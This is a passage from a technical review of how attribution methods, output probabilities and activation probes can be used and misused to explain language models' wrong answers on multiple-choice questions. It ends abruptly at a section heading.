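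On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for position preference in BERT and 0.66 in ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. The same measure can also describe preferences for particular tokens. On sequences of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient in ModernBERT had almost no position preference (0.05) but strongly favoured certain marks (0.56).

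Some of this bias may come from the models rather than the methods. Random labels guarantee that no token predicts the label, but a model trained on them may still respond more strongly to the first token than to the others, and an accurate attribution would show this. Kamp and colleagues trained each model from ten random seeds and found that the bias varied between seeds by more than sampling noise could explain. Different methods also gave different results for the same trained models, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Because the bias depends on both, an analyst can't apply a fixed correction for each method and has to run the control on the model under study.

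The design of their second experiment would work well for answer options. The task was to detect whether a text described causes and effects, and both models did it almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences of the same kind, which the researchers presented in all six orders. If the explanations had no position preference, the highest-scoring word would fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT's explanations of causal texts, the bias ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of Shapley values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. These biases are much lower than most from the random data, though part of the drop may come from having only three positions instead of 20.

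Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders, or four if the analyst only rotates them. In each order, the scores should follow C's text rather than stay with the third position. Models have letter and position preferences, so reordering may also change the answer. The analyst should therefore start with the orders in which the model still chooses the text about steam. A change in the scores there is easier to blame on the method, although the model may reach the same answer in a different way.

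Reordering the options can't show whether the method gives high scores to particular words, because the words move with the option. To test this, the analyst replaces C's text with a statement of similar length and word frequency, such as "Light bounces off the metal". If "bounces" scores as high as "travels" did, the method may give high scores to verbs in that position. If "metal" keeps its score although the option no longer mentions heat, the score probably didn't depend on the claim about conduction.

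### Highlights that miss a known source

Researchers can test the methods more directly on language models when they know where an answer came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues gave models short passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training (*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, 2025). In one example, the passage says that a football club from Newport has its headquarters in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise say "Newport" answers "Ankara", the word almost certainly came from the passage, and a good explanation should highlight it there.

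The experiments tested five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. The table shows each method's score, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the answer word. A score of 1 means the word always came first, and a word that always came third would score 0.33.

| Method | One passage | Two passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 (mean) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 (mean) |
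| Leave-one-out | 0.175 (median) | Not given, highly variable |
| Attention | 0.147 (mean) | 0.162 (mean) |

Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it builds the representation of the current one. MechLight, the researchers' method, finds the part of the network that most favours the given answer over its rival and shows which words that part attends to.

So a method often failed to rank the copied word first, and sometimes left it out of the top five. Sun and colleagues examined 50 such omissions from each dataset. In short passages, the methods often highlighted punctuation or words like "The". In long ones, they highlighted names and descriptions next to the answer. They also highlighted question words such as "Who". The highlighting of text next to the answer is a particular concern for answer options. If a method can give a word's credit to its neighbours, some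 of C's score may belong to the end of option B, which comes just before it in the prompt.

When the prompt contained two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients gave more weight to the passage nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods gave more weight to the earlier one. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the passages. They suggest that the models' own sensitivity to position may be partly responsible, but they don't separate this from the effect of the methods.

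The poor results for integrated gradients may also have a numerical cause. The researchers used only 10 steps between the baseline and the input, and Nguyen found large errors even with 50 steps in a different kind of model. Larger or instruction-tuned models could give different results. But the tests had an unusually clear right answer, a single word that the model copied. If highlights can miss that word, the absence of "metal" from the highlights isn't good evidence that the model ignored the word.

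### Maps that hardly depend on the answer or the model

An explanation of B should differ from an explanation of A, but attribution methods don't always produce different ones. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on image classifiers, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) used seven methods to explain the same image for several classes and correlated the resulting maps. Most of the methods produced similar maps for every class, and only Grad-CAM, a method designed for image networks, clearly distinguished between classes. One possible reason is that gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the input, which is the same for every class and can dominate the result.

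That work gives no comparable figure for multiple-choice answers by current language models, but the check is easy to run. The analyst computes attributions for the logits of A, B, C and D separately and compares the signed scores. Some similarity is legitimate, because a word in the question may raise all four logits together. Subtracting the average of the four maps from each one removes this shared part, which can't affect the options' relative probabilities. If "metal" stands out for C before the subtraction but not after, it doesn't distinguish C from the other answers.

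The check doesn't work on an unsigned map of the margin. Explaining "C and not B" instead of "B and not C" reverses the sign of every score but leaves the absolute values the same, so even a perfect method would appear to ignore the answer.

To test whether a map depends on the model, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually starting at the output and working down through the layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe two methods for image classifiers, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, whose maps hardly changed when the top layers were random. The maps looked convincing because they partly reconstructed the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applies the test to integrated gradients on a BERT classifier. Randomizing only the final classification layer changed the value reported for "it is such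 a fantastic movie" from 4.34 to −0.84.

For the spoon question, the analyst can compare the five highest-scoring words before and after randomizing the model's weights. The question and options contain 40 words, so two unrelated lists of five would share 0.6 words on average. If four of the five stay the same, the list mostly reflects the prompt and the method.

A method can fail these tests even if its scores depend on the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original tests discarded the signs of the scores, and that some failures may be due to the choice of task. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), methods that remove parts of the input passed reliably on image classifiers and a model of wine quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that passing isn't enough, because a method can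 react to the weights and still be uninformative for the purpose at hand. A map may change completely when the model's weights are randomized and still give too much credit to the last option.

### A second method and another baseline

If "metal" appears in one method's explanation and not in another's, at least one of the methods is unreliable in this case. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset. They suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But this result is partly arithmetic, because if most methods spread their highest scores fairly evenly across positions, the one furthest from an even spread will also be furthest from the other methods.

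Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a bias. In tests by Sun and colleagues, leave-one-out and integrated gradients both favoured the later passage, so they could easily agree on a word near the end of a prompt because of its position. Combining methods that work differently is better, provided that each has done well on the model in question. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites earlier work in which attention-based attributions were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

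The baseline can also change the result. With integrated gradients, a token identical to the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. Nielsen and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the best baseline even for images, where researchers use black, blurred, average and random images. With text, the analyst can compare results using a padding token, an average word vector and a replacement word as baselines, and a conclusion about "metal" should hold for all three.

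### Deleted words and fluent replacements

A prompt with missing words is often unlike the running text that language models learn to continue in training. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". When the output changes after such a deletion, part of the change may come from the broken text rather than from the loss of the word's meaning.

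Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural the edited texts are to a model. They took 200 film-review sentences and noted how improbable the model, Gemma-2b, found each one. They counted an edited sentence as unnatural if it was less probable than 99 percent of the originals. The edits changed between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens, choosing those that an attribution method had scored highest. The table gives the share of unnatural sentences, with the range over three attribution methods:

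| Edit | Instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replace them with an "unknown word" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Hide them from the attention mechanism | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Replace them with fluent text | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh generated the fluent text with a second language model, the editor, which they had trained to fill gaps so that the sentence fit a requested label. The instruction-tuned column is more relevant to a chat model answering test questions. Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to broken text, so evidence from fine-tuned classifiers can understate the risks of deletion.

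The choice of edit also affected which attribution method looked best. For the instruction-tuned model, using three different editors gave similar rankings of the methods, but deletion and masking gave quite different ones. The researchers judged each method by the share of tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, that the editor had to change before the model gave its second-choice label. A lower share is better, and they stopped at 50 percent. On the film reviews, leave-one-out needed an average of about 41 percent and a random choice of tokens about 45 percent. On news articles with four topics, no method consistently beat random choice. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to interpret a few retained words, but it comes from one small model, and an editor may be able to change the label through words that mattered little in the original.

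Fluent replacements can also mislead. If the editor replaces "metal" with "steel", option C still makes the same claim and the model's answer probably won't change, so "metal" would look unimportant. Mihaila and colleagues describe the same problem with "terrible", which a language model may replace with "poor" when the test requires "great". Their instructions therefore forbid near-synonyms when the aim is to change the label, and they require all the unmasked words to stay unchanged. A free paraphrase would also change tone and grammar, and nobody could tell which change affected the output.

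The researchers tested their method on BERT classifiers and measured how well its scores agreed with the words people had marked. On film reviews, it scored 0.681, while an earlier method based on free paraphrases scored 0.439, where 0.5 is chance. These figures measure how plausible the scores are to readers, not how faithful they are to the classifier. The researchers also left out every sentence the classifier got wrong.

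Methods that replace words with natural-looking alternatives still need the weight-randomisation test, because the model that proposes the replacements can mask the model under study. *Double Trouble* (2021) compares ordinary leave-one-out with a version that replaces each word with alternatives proposed by BERT. Randomising the text classifier changed the sign of 71 percent of the leave-one-out scores on film reviews, compared with 62 percent of the scores from BERT's replacements. The average size of the change was also smaller with BERT, at 0.31 instead of 0.46. If BERT usually proposes the original word or something close to it, the score will be near zero whatever the classifier has learned.

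### Answering from the options alone

A word that passes every control may still not show that the model found its option plausible, because a model can use the words in the options to work out what the question is about. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks and gave four models only the options, after a few worked examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter, with a largest gain of 33 percentage points. LLaMA-2 70B chose the correct answer 58.5 percent of the time on HellaSwag. People wrote that benchmark's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

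To test for memorised answers, the researchers kept the question but removed anything that could distinguish the options, for instance by giving the correct text under all four letters. The models then rarely beat the baseline, and never by much. Next, the researchers had the models judge each option separately. In several cases this reproduced only part of the accuracy, which suggests that the models also compared options with one another. Given three odd numbers and one even number, for example, a model might pick the even one.

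Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They also examined 43 correct answers by LLaMA-2 on ARC, a science benchmark, where one of the options answered the guessed question. In 42 percent of these, the guessed question meant the same as the original. Some models can therefore use the options to recover the question, at least sometimes.

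All four models came out in 2023, but *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that newer models, including some that reason before answering, also score above chance from the options alone. Much longer reasoning did not significantly increase this accuracy.

In the spoon question, "metal" and "travels" in option C suggest that the topic is how heat moves. That could make the model prefer B, which is also about heat moving, to A, which is about sunlight. An attribution of B's logit would then correctly give "metal" a high score, even if the model never found C plausible. The analyst can check for this by repeating the attribution without the question. If "metal" scores just as high, its effect doesn't depend on whether C answers the question.

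### Competitor, context or ruled-out option

Replacing C's text and recording all four logits can separate these cases. Let r be the average logit of the remaining options A and D. The analyst calculates x_C − r and x_B − r with the original text and again with the replacement. The first shows whether C's text helped C, and the second shows whether it affected the contest between B and the options that stayed the same. In these invented examples, A and D have equal logits:

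| Role of C's text | Probability of C, original | x_C − r, original → replaced | x_B − r, original → replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a close competitor | 0.26 | 3.0 → 0.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Supports a remote option | 0.002 | −2.0 → −4.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Supplies context | 0.006 | −1.0 → −1.0 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
| Lets the model rule C out | 0.002 | −2.0 → 1.0 | 4.0 → 4.0 |

The first two rows have the same change of 2.5 logits, so only the original probability shows that C was a serious candidate in one and not in the other. Constructed models 1 and 2 differ in the same way. In the third row, C's text raises B relative to A and D without helping C. In the last row, C does better when its own text is removed, as in constructed model 3. Real texts can have several of these effects at once, and A and D may move in opposite directions, which an average would hide, so the four logits should be shown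 separately.

Leaving option C blank is a poor version of this test because an empty option can hardly be correct. Its logit may fall in almost any model, so any option's text would appear to support that option. Replacing C with "None of the above" isn't neutral either, because the replacement becomes the right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models' scores after this change correlated at 0.87 with their original scores, compared with 0.99 when "All of the above" was added as a fifth, wrong option. The change seems to test a somewhat different ability.

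The analyst should use several ordinary wrong statements instead, and make the same kind of replacement in A and D. If replacing A's text also lowers A's logit by 2.5, the drop for C is not unusual. The choice of statements can also show which part of C's text mattered. "Light bounces off the metal" keeps the material but removes the heat, while "Trade travels through the port" keeps the verb but removes the physics. If B's logit falls relative to A's only with the second statement, C's text was probably helping to set the topic.

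## Looking for the correct answer inside the model

The logits show how probable C was when the model answered B. If that probability was tiny, as in constructed models 2 and 3, someone may still claim that the model "knew" the answer and failed to give it. This claim is about the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to the logits. Testing it requires access to the activations and usually a probe, neither of which is needed if C already has a quarter of the probability.

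### Training a probe on multiple-choice questions

To build a probe, an analyst runs the model on many questions with known answers and records the activations just before it writes the answer letter. At that point each layer holds a vector h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns this vector into one score per option:

s = Wᵀh + b

Training adjusts W and b so that the correct option gets the highest score as often as possible, while the language model itself stays the same. The analyst then picks a layer on a second set of questions and measures the probe's accuracy on a third. The figure of interest is

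probe accuracy on errors = (errors on which the probe picks the correct option) / (all errors)

A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time. A probe that detects the model's answer and guesses among the other three would be right on 33 percent of errors, so one third is the safer baseline. With two options, this shortcut could score 100 percent on errors. Training only on errors makes the shortcut easy to learn, so it is better to train on all questions and test on the errors. It is also better to keep all reordered copies of a question together, in either the training set or the test set.

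*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on errors, in a task with about 50 candidate values. The probe identified the correct value in 73.9 percent of the trials on which the model had answered wrongly. Ruling out the model's answer would barely narrow the choice, so the final layer very probably carried information about the correct value.

### What probes read and what models answer

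In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. They call the mismatch between the knowledge probe's prediction and the model's answer the knowledge-prediction gap.

They measured it for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven sets of questions. The table shows five of the results for Llama, in percent:

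| Questions | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Agreement between them | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 73 to 87 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 45 to 66 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic problems) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 6 to 37 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 | 0 to 10 |
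| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 1 to 7 |

The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of the model's errors on which the probe was right, calculated from the other three columns. On TruthfulQA, the probe was right 19.6 points more often than the model, so it must have been right on at least 45 percent of the questions the model got wrong. The probe and the model disagreed on only 37.9 percent of all questions, so that share can be at most 66 percent.

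The spoon question resembles those in the last two rows. On such questions the probe almost always picked the same wrong option as the model, so these results give little support to a general claim that models know the answers they get wrong. But the low figures don't prove that the activations lacked the correct answer. The model's own choice is a good clue to the right option, so training can produce a probe that mostly reads that choice. Park and colleagues also considered only layers where the prediction probe could read the model's answer at least 85 percent of the time.

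The high figures at the top of the table also have more than one explanation. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is "undetermined", because the passage doesn't contain enough evidence. Llama chose this option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. However, their probes were trained on other BBQ questions and could have learned from them that "undetermined" is often right. That knowledge about the benchmark would come from the probes' training rather than from Llama.

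### Shifting the activations

Park and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the knowledge probe's reading. Their method, KAPPA, changes the activations as the model answers:

h′ = h + Wₚ(WₚᵀWₚ)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

Here s_know and s_pred are the two probes' scores, and Wₚ holds the prediction probe's weights. This is the smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. In the experiments, they also multiplied s_know by 30 when changing one layer and by 10 when changing several.

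With changes to six layers, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 73.5 percent on TruthfulQA, from 59.9 to 76.8 percent on BBQ-Age, and from 32.6 to 36.6 percent on GSM8k. The larger Qwen3 14B rose from 71.6 to 77.7 percent on TruthfulQA. The benefit was smaller when Qwen 2.5 7B answered in its own words. Its accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6 to 90.7 percent on GSM8k.

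These gains show that the shift moves the model's answer towards the one the probe favours, but not that this answer was a serious candidate before the shift. If an analyst replaced s_know with scores that favoured A, the same formula would push the model towards A. A useful test would therefore measure how well a shift works when the right answer comes from outside the model.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, made such a comparison. Their prompts list several pairs of names and tasks, add distracting text, and ask which task belongs to one of the names. After an error, they pushed the activations towards the correct task from the answer key, towards the task a probe had read, or in a random direction. The table shows how many errors each push repaired in Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public snapshots from its training:

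| Training step | Errors | Task from the answer key | Task the probe read | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, pushes guided by the answer key repaired 80 percent of the errors, while pushes guided by the probe repaired only 19 percent. The model could produce many correct answers once someone supplied them, even when the probe seldom found them in its activations, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the answer was already there. The probe's 174 repairs at the end of training are more informative because no answer key guided them, but they still don't show that the model itself uses the direction of those pushes.

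Testing a probe on a different subject also helps show whether it detects knowledge. When Park and colleagues applied KAPPA to one set of questions using probes trained on another, many of the transfers had limited success. The better ones were between sets that require similar skills. For example, probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, although the two sets use different answer symbols. This suggests that the probes learned more than the symbols, but not a signal of correctness that works on every set.

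### Correct answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied factual questions without listed options. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so that one measure applies to both outputs and activations:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

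If K is 1, the model knows the answer fully by that scoring method. External methods score an answer by the probability the model assigns to the answer's text, or to the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

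They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and subject. The relative gap averaged 40 percent and was 14 percent for Llama-3-8B and 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

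One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of the text | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

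The model's probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, so K is 0.375, whereas the probe's scores rank all eight correctly, so K is 1. But the probe's score estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and it is below one half for all six answers. A perfect ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a high estimate for even the best answer.

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent when they also required the answer's probability to be below 1 percent. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3 percent, about the same as C in constructed models 2 and 3. These are real cases in which the model almost never outputs the answer that ranks first internally.

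But the probe read the activations after the researchers had supplied the correct answer. The result shows that the activations distinguish that answer from wrong ones, which is closer to the model recognising the answer than to representing it while writing "BMW". A probe would also find recognition on multiple-choice questions, because the prompt includes the correct option.

The recognition was far from reliable. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3 percent of the questions. When the researchers used the probe to select a sample, the selected answer was correct for only 23.7 percent of the questions, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answers. The comparison between internal and external scores was also uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions with marked answers and gave the external methods no such training. A method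 trained to score answers from the model's probabilities might have narrowed the gap.

### Information that the logits already contain

Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this matters with an example. Suppose X and Y are the only options and each is correct half the time. The logit of X is always 0. The logit of Y is −1 if Y is correct and −2 if it isn't. The model always answers X, so it errs whenever Y is correct. A probe of the activations could identify Y as the correct answer on every one of these errors, but so could anyone who looked at Y's logit, because the output still contains all the information about which answer is correct.

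On those errors, Y has a probability of 27 percent. If we change Y's logits to −6 and −7, its probability on errors falls to 0.25 percent, but a probe could still be right every time. Perfect accuracy on errors therefore doesn't show whether Y is a close competitor or a remote one.

The same study compared two classifiers on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. The one trained on the final layer's activations predicted the correct task 14.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on the logits of the candidate tasks did so 18.1 percent of the time. A finer comparison of their predicted probabilities found no clear difference. The test was hard, with only about 20 training examples per candidate and prompts in unfamiliar wording, so it doesn't rule out that the activations contained more information.

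In another test of the same model, a probe on the best layer identified the correct task in 225 of the 272 cases where the model answered wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that in 147 of those 225 cases, the model had given the correct task less than one sixth of the output probability (an even share among the six tasks in the prompt). Inferring from the probe that the correct answer still had a good share of the output probability would therefore have been wrong about two thirds of the time.

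### Whether the support survives rewording

A probe reads one prompt at a time, and a slight change of wording may change the reading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far a model's activations move when a question changes in wording, format, context or language. They first removed the part of the movement that all questions had in common, and then calculated

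stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the remaining movement divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. A stability of 0.5 means that rewording a question moved its activations as far as switching to another question would. The averages for 16 models, on 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, ran from 0.43 to 0.68. Larger models were often more accurate without being more stable.

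Among questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, it was more accurate on the more stable ones under new kinds of rewording. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8 percent of the stable questions correctly after rewording, and 66.3 percent of the unstable ones. Familiar facts may be both more stable and easier to retrieve, so the difference doesn't establish that stability caused the correct answers.

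Shi and colleagues also ran a causal test. They copied activations from the original form of a question into the model while it processed a reworded form. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the correct answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the activations came from a different question of the same kind. Around the middle of the network, the figures were 38 and 36 percent. Activations specific to the question therefore affect the answer mainly in late layers, where the copied activations may already contain the answer the model was about to write.

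The study starts from correct answers, so it doesn't measure support for rejected ones. Its approach would still be a good check on a claim about the spoon question. If a probe picks C for the original wording but D for a paraphrase and A for a French translation, the first result is poor evidence that the answer was encoded in the model.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a stable reading may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction although probes could recover little about the count, so a probe can also miss activations that affect the answer.

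*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses the information a probe has found by deleting that information and measuring the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how important the information was for the task. It also cites cases in which highly accurate probes had exploited the task's format.

For the spoon question, the analyst could remove the direction the probe uses to recognise C and measure the margin again. If C's logit falls, the model was using some of that information in C's favour. If nothing changes, the model probably contained the information without using it, although a second copy may exist elsewhere in the model. Removal tests this better than KAPPA, because KAPPA adds a strong signal that the model would not have produced itself. For comparison, the analyst should also remove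 random directions of the same size and the directions for A and D, since any damage to the activations can move the logits.

In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it was sure of its earlier answers. The model stood by a correct answer 67.5 percent of the time, and 82.5 percent of the time after the researchers switched off five attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. When the earlier answer was wrong, the model still answered "no" every time. Without this control, the increase could have been a general push towards "yes".

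A probe may also detect something other than correctness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes for truth may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a similar problem for models that reason in writing, where a probe may detect the words the model is about to write rather than the conclusion it will reach. For example, if the reasoning mentions heat travelling through the metal only in order to reject option C, a probe might well detect C in the activations just before "metal".

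### A mark of correctness on each option

Some researchers have proposed that a model scores each option for correctness as it reads, then chooses the option with the highest score. The activations would then contain C's score by the last token of "Heat travels through the metal". If models answered this way, a high score for C could explain why an attribution method retains C's words, and it would be natural to say that the model found C plausible.

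This can't be the whole mechanism, because a language model processes its input from left to right and can't revise what it computed for an earlier token. Some options are neither correct nor incorrect until later text arrives. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock, paper, scissors, the first option has no correct score before the second appears. The same is true if the question comes after the options. "Heat travels through the metal" is right for a question about a spoon in tea but wrong for one about a spoon on a sunny windowsill, and the model hasn't seen the question when it reaches the end of the option.

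Experiments on Llama 3 models make it less likely that a model uses such marks when it can and another mechanism when it can't. Three combinations of model and question type reached at least 90 percent accuracy both with the question first and with the options first. On easy science questions, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 98.6 percent with the question first and 91.8 percent with the options first. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly the same in both formats, and the strongest ones ranked in the same order. Since the model can't mark the options when the question comes last, the shared heads suggest a mechanism that doesn't need marks.

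The evidence covers only one family of models and only direct contributions to the output. Marks on the options could act indirectly, through other parts of the network. Accuracy is somewhat lower when the options come first, which would fit with the marks giving some help. The argument doesn't apply to probes like those of Park and colleagues, which read the activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed all of it. But it does count against treating activity at C's own words as the model's judgment of C.

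### When an internal state counts as a belief

The intervention tests address only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like state, which is that the model uses it. In their example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If changing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the state guides its answers. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A system that tried to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would be quite different from an honest system's.

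The other conditions narrow down what the state represents. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain a model's successes, but researchers can check it only on settled facts. On those facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners accept, so a probe could have learned one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't treat "even" and "odd" as both true. However, many things other than belief are coherent, including what most Westerners accept.

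Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since a reading method that works only for one subject can't reveal beliefs about another. They cite some evidence against uniformity. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences. The limited transfer that Park and colleagues found is also evidence against it.

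Attribution, output probability and probes can each test only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Attribution | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Yes, for the output | Yes, on new questions |
| Coherence | No, only whether similar words matter after rewording | Yes, for the output | Yes, with negations and paraphrases |
| Uniformity | No | Yes, by comparing subjects | Yes, by training on one subject and testing on another |
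| Use | Partly, as it shows which inputs affect the answer but not which internal state does | No | Only together with an intervention |

Output probability can pass the first three tests and still not be the internal state that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for. In 2024 they doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in language models, partly because the usual methods for measuring people's beliefs rely on bets, and a model can't collect winnings. Smolin and Wilder have since weakened this doubt for capable models. The hidden number they assign to each case also predicted a model's decisions under new kinds of instruction and even in a new subject area. The probabilities that models stated in words measured that number relatively well. This approach needs no access to activations, so it also works for commercial models.

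Whichever approach the analyst takes, a single error can't satisfy the conditions, because they concern many questions. Someone who says that the model believed in conduction when it answered B should be able to show that it answers questions about metal pans and wooden handles accordingly, that it rejects the statement "heat doesn't travel through metal", and that changing the internal state said to be the belief changes these answers together.

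## What attributions of real errors have found

A few studies apply attribution to errors that models made on ordinary tasks. None directly tests how plausible the model still found the rejected answer, but they show what the explanations of such errors contain and how far these support a claim about the correct answer.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* comes closest to the spoon question because it explains the margin between the token a model wrote and a better one. The researchers collected 926 failures by two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four benchmarks: IFEval (following format instructions), GAIA2 (long tasks in a simulated collection of apps), MATH (mathematics problems), and EvalPlus (writing working code). Only about a fifth of the failures were usable.

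### Finding the wrong token and its alternative

A free-form answer has no option letters, so the researchers first looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and tokens no more than three places apart in 87 to 89 percent.

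The alternative token had to repair the answer. When the researchers substituted it for the wrong token and let the model continue, the model had to get back on a correct course. They also required a margin above 1, partly because a change in numerical precision can shift the difference between two logits by about 0.5. The table shows the percentage of failures that dropped out at each stage. (The published figures don't add up to exactly 100.)

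| Benchmark | Failures | Output never ended | No agreed wrong token | No token that repaired the answer | Margin too small | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 17.3 | 0 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 20.8 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12 | 5 | 68 | 0 | 17.0 |
| MATH | 91 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 37.7 | 13.3 | 40.7 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 0 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 0 | 19.6 |

The sample therefore includes only errors that one token could repair, not those that build up over several steps. A successful repair doesn't show that the model found the better token plausible, because the researchers supplied that token.

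The margin requirement excludes near-ties, the errors in which the rejected answer was still most plausible. At a margin of 1, the correct token has at most 27 percent of the probability. Constructed model 1 is exactly at that limit and would have failed the requirement, while constructed models 2 and 3 would have passed.

However, the requirement removed few failures: none on GAIA2 and EvalPlus, about one in twelve of the cases that reached that stage on IFEval, and about a quarter on MATH. Near-ties therefore seem uncommon outside MATH, at least among errors with a one-token repair, but the study can't show what attributions for near-ties look like.

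### Too little weight on the words that mattered

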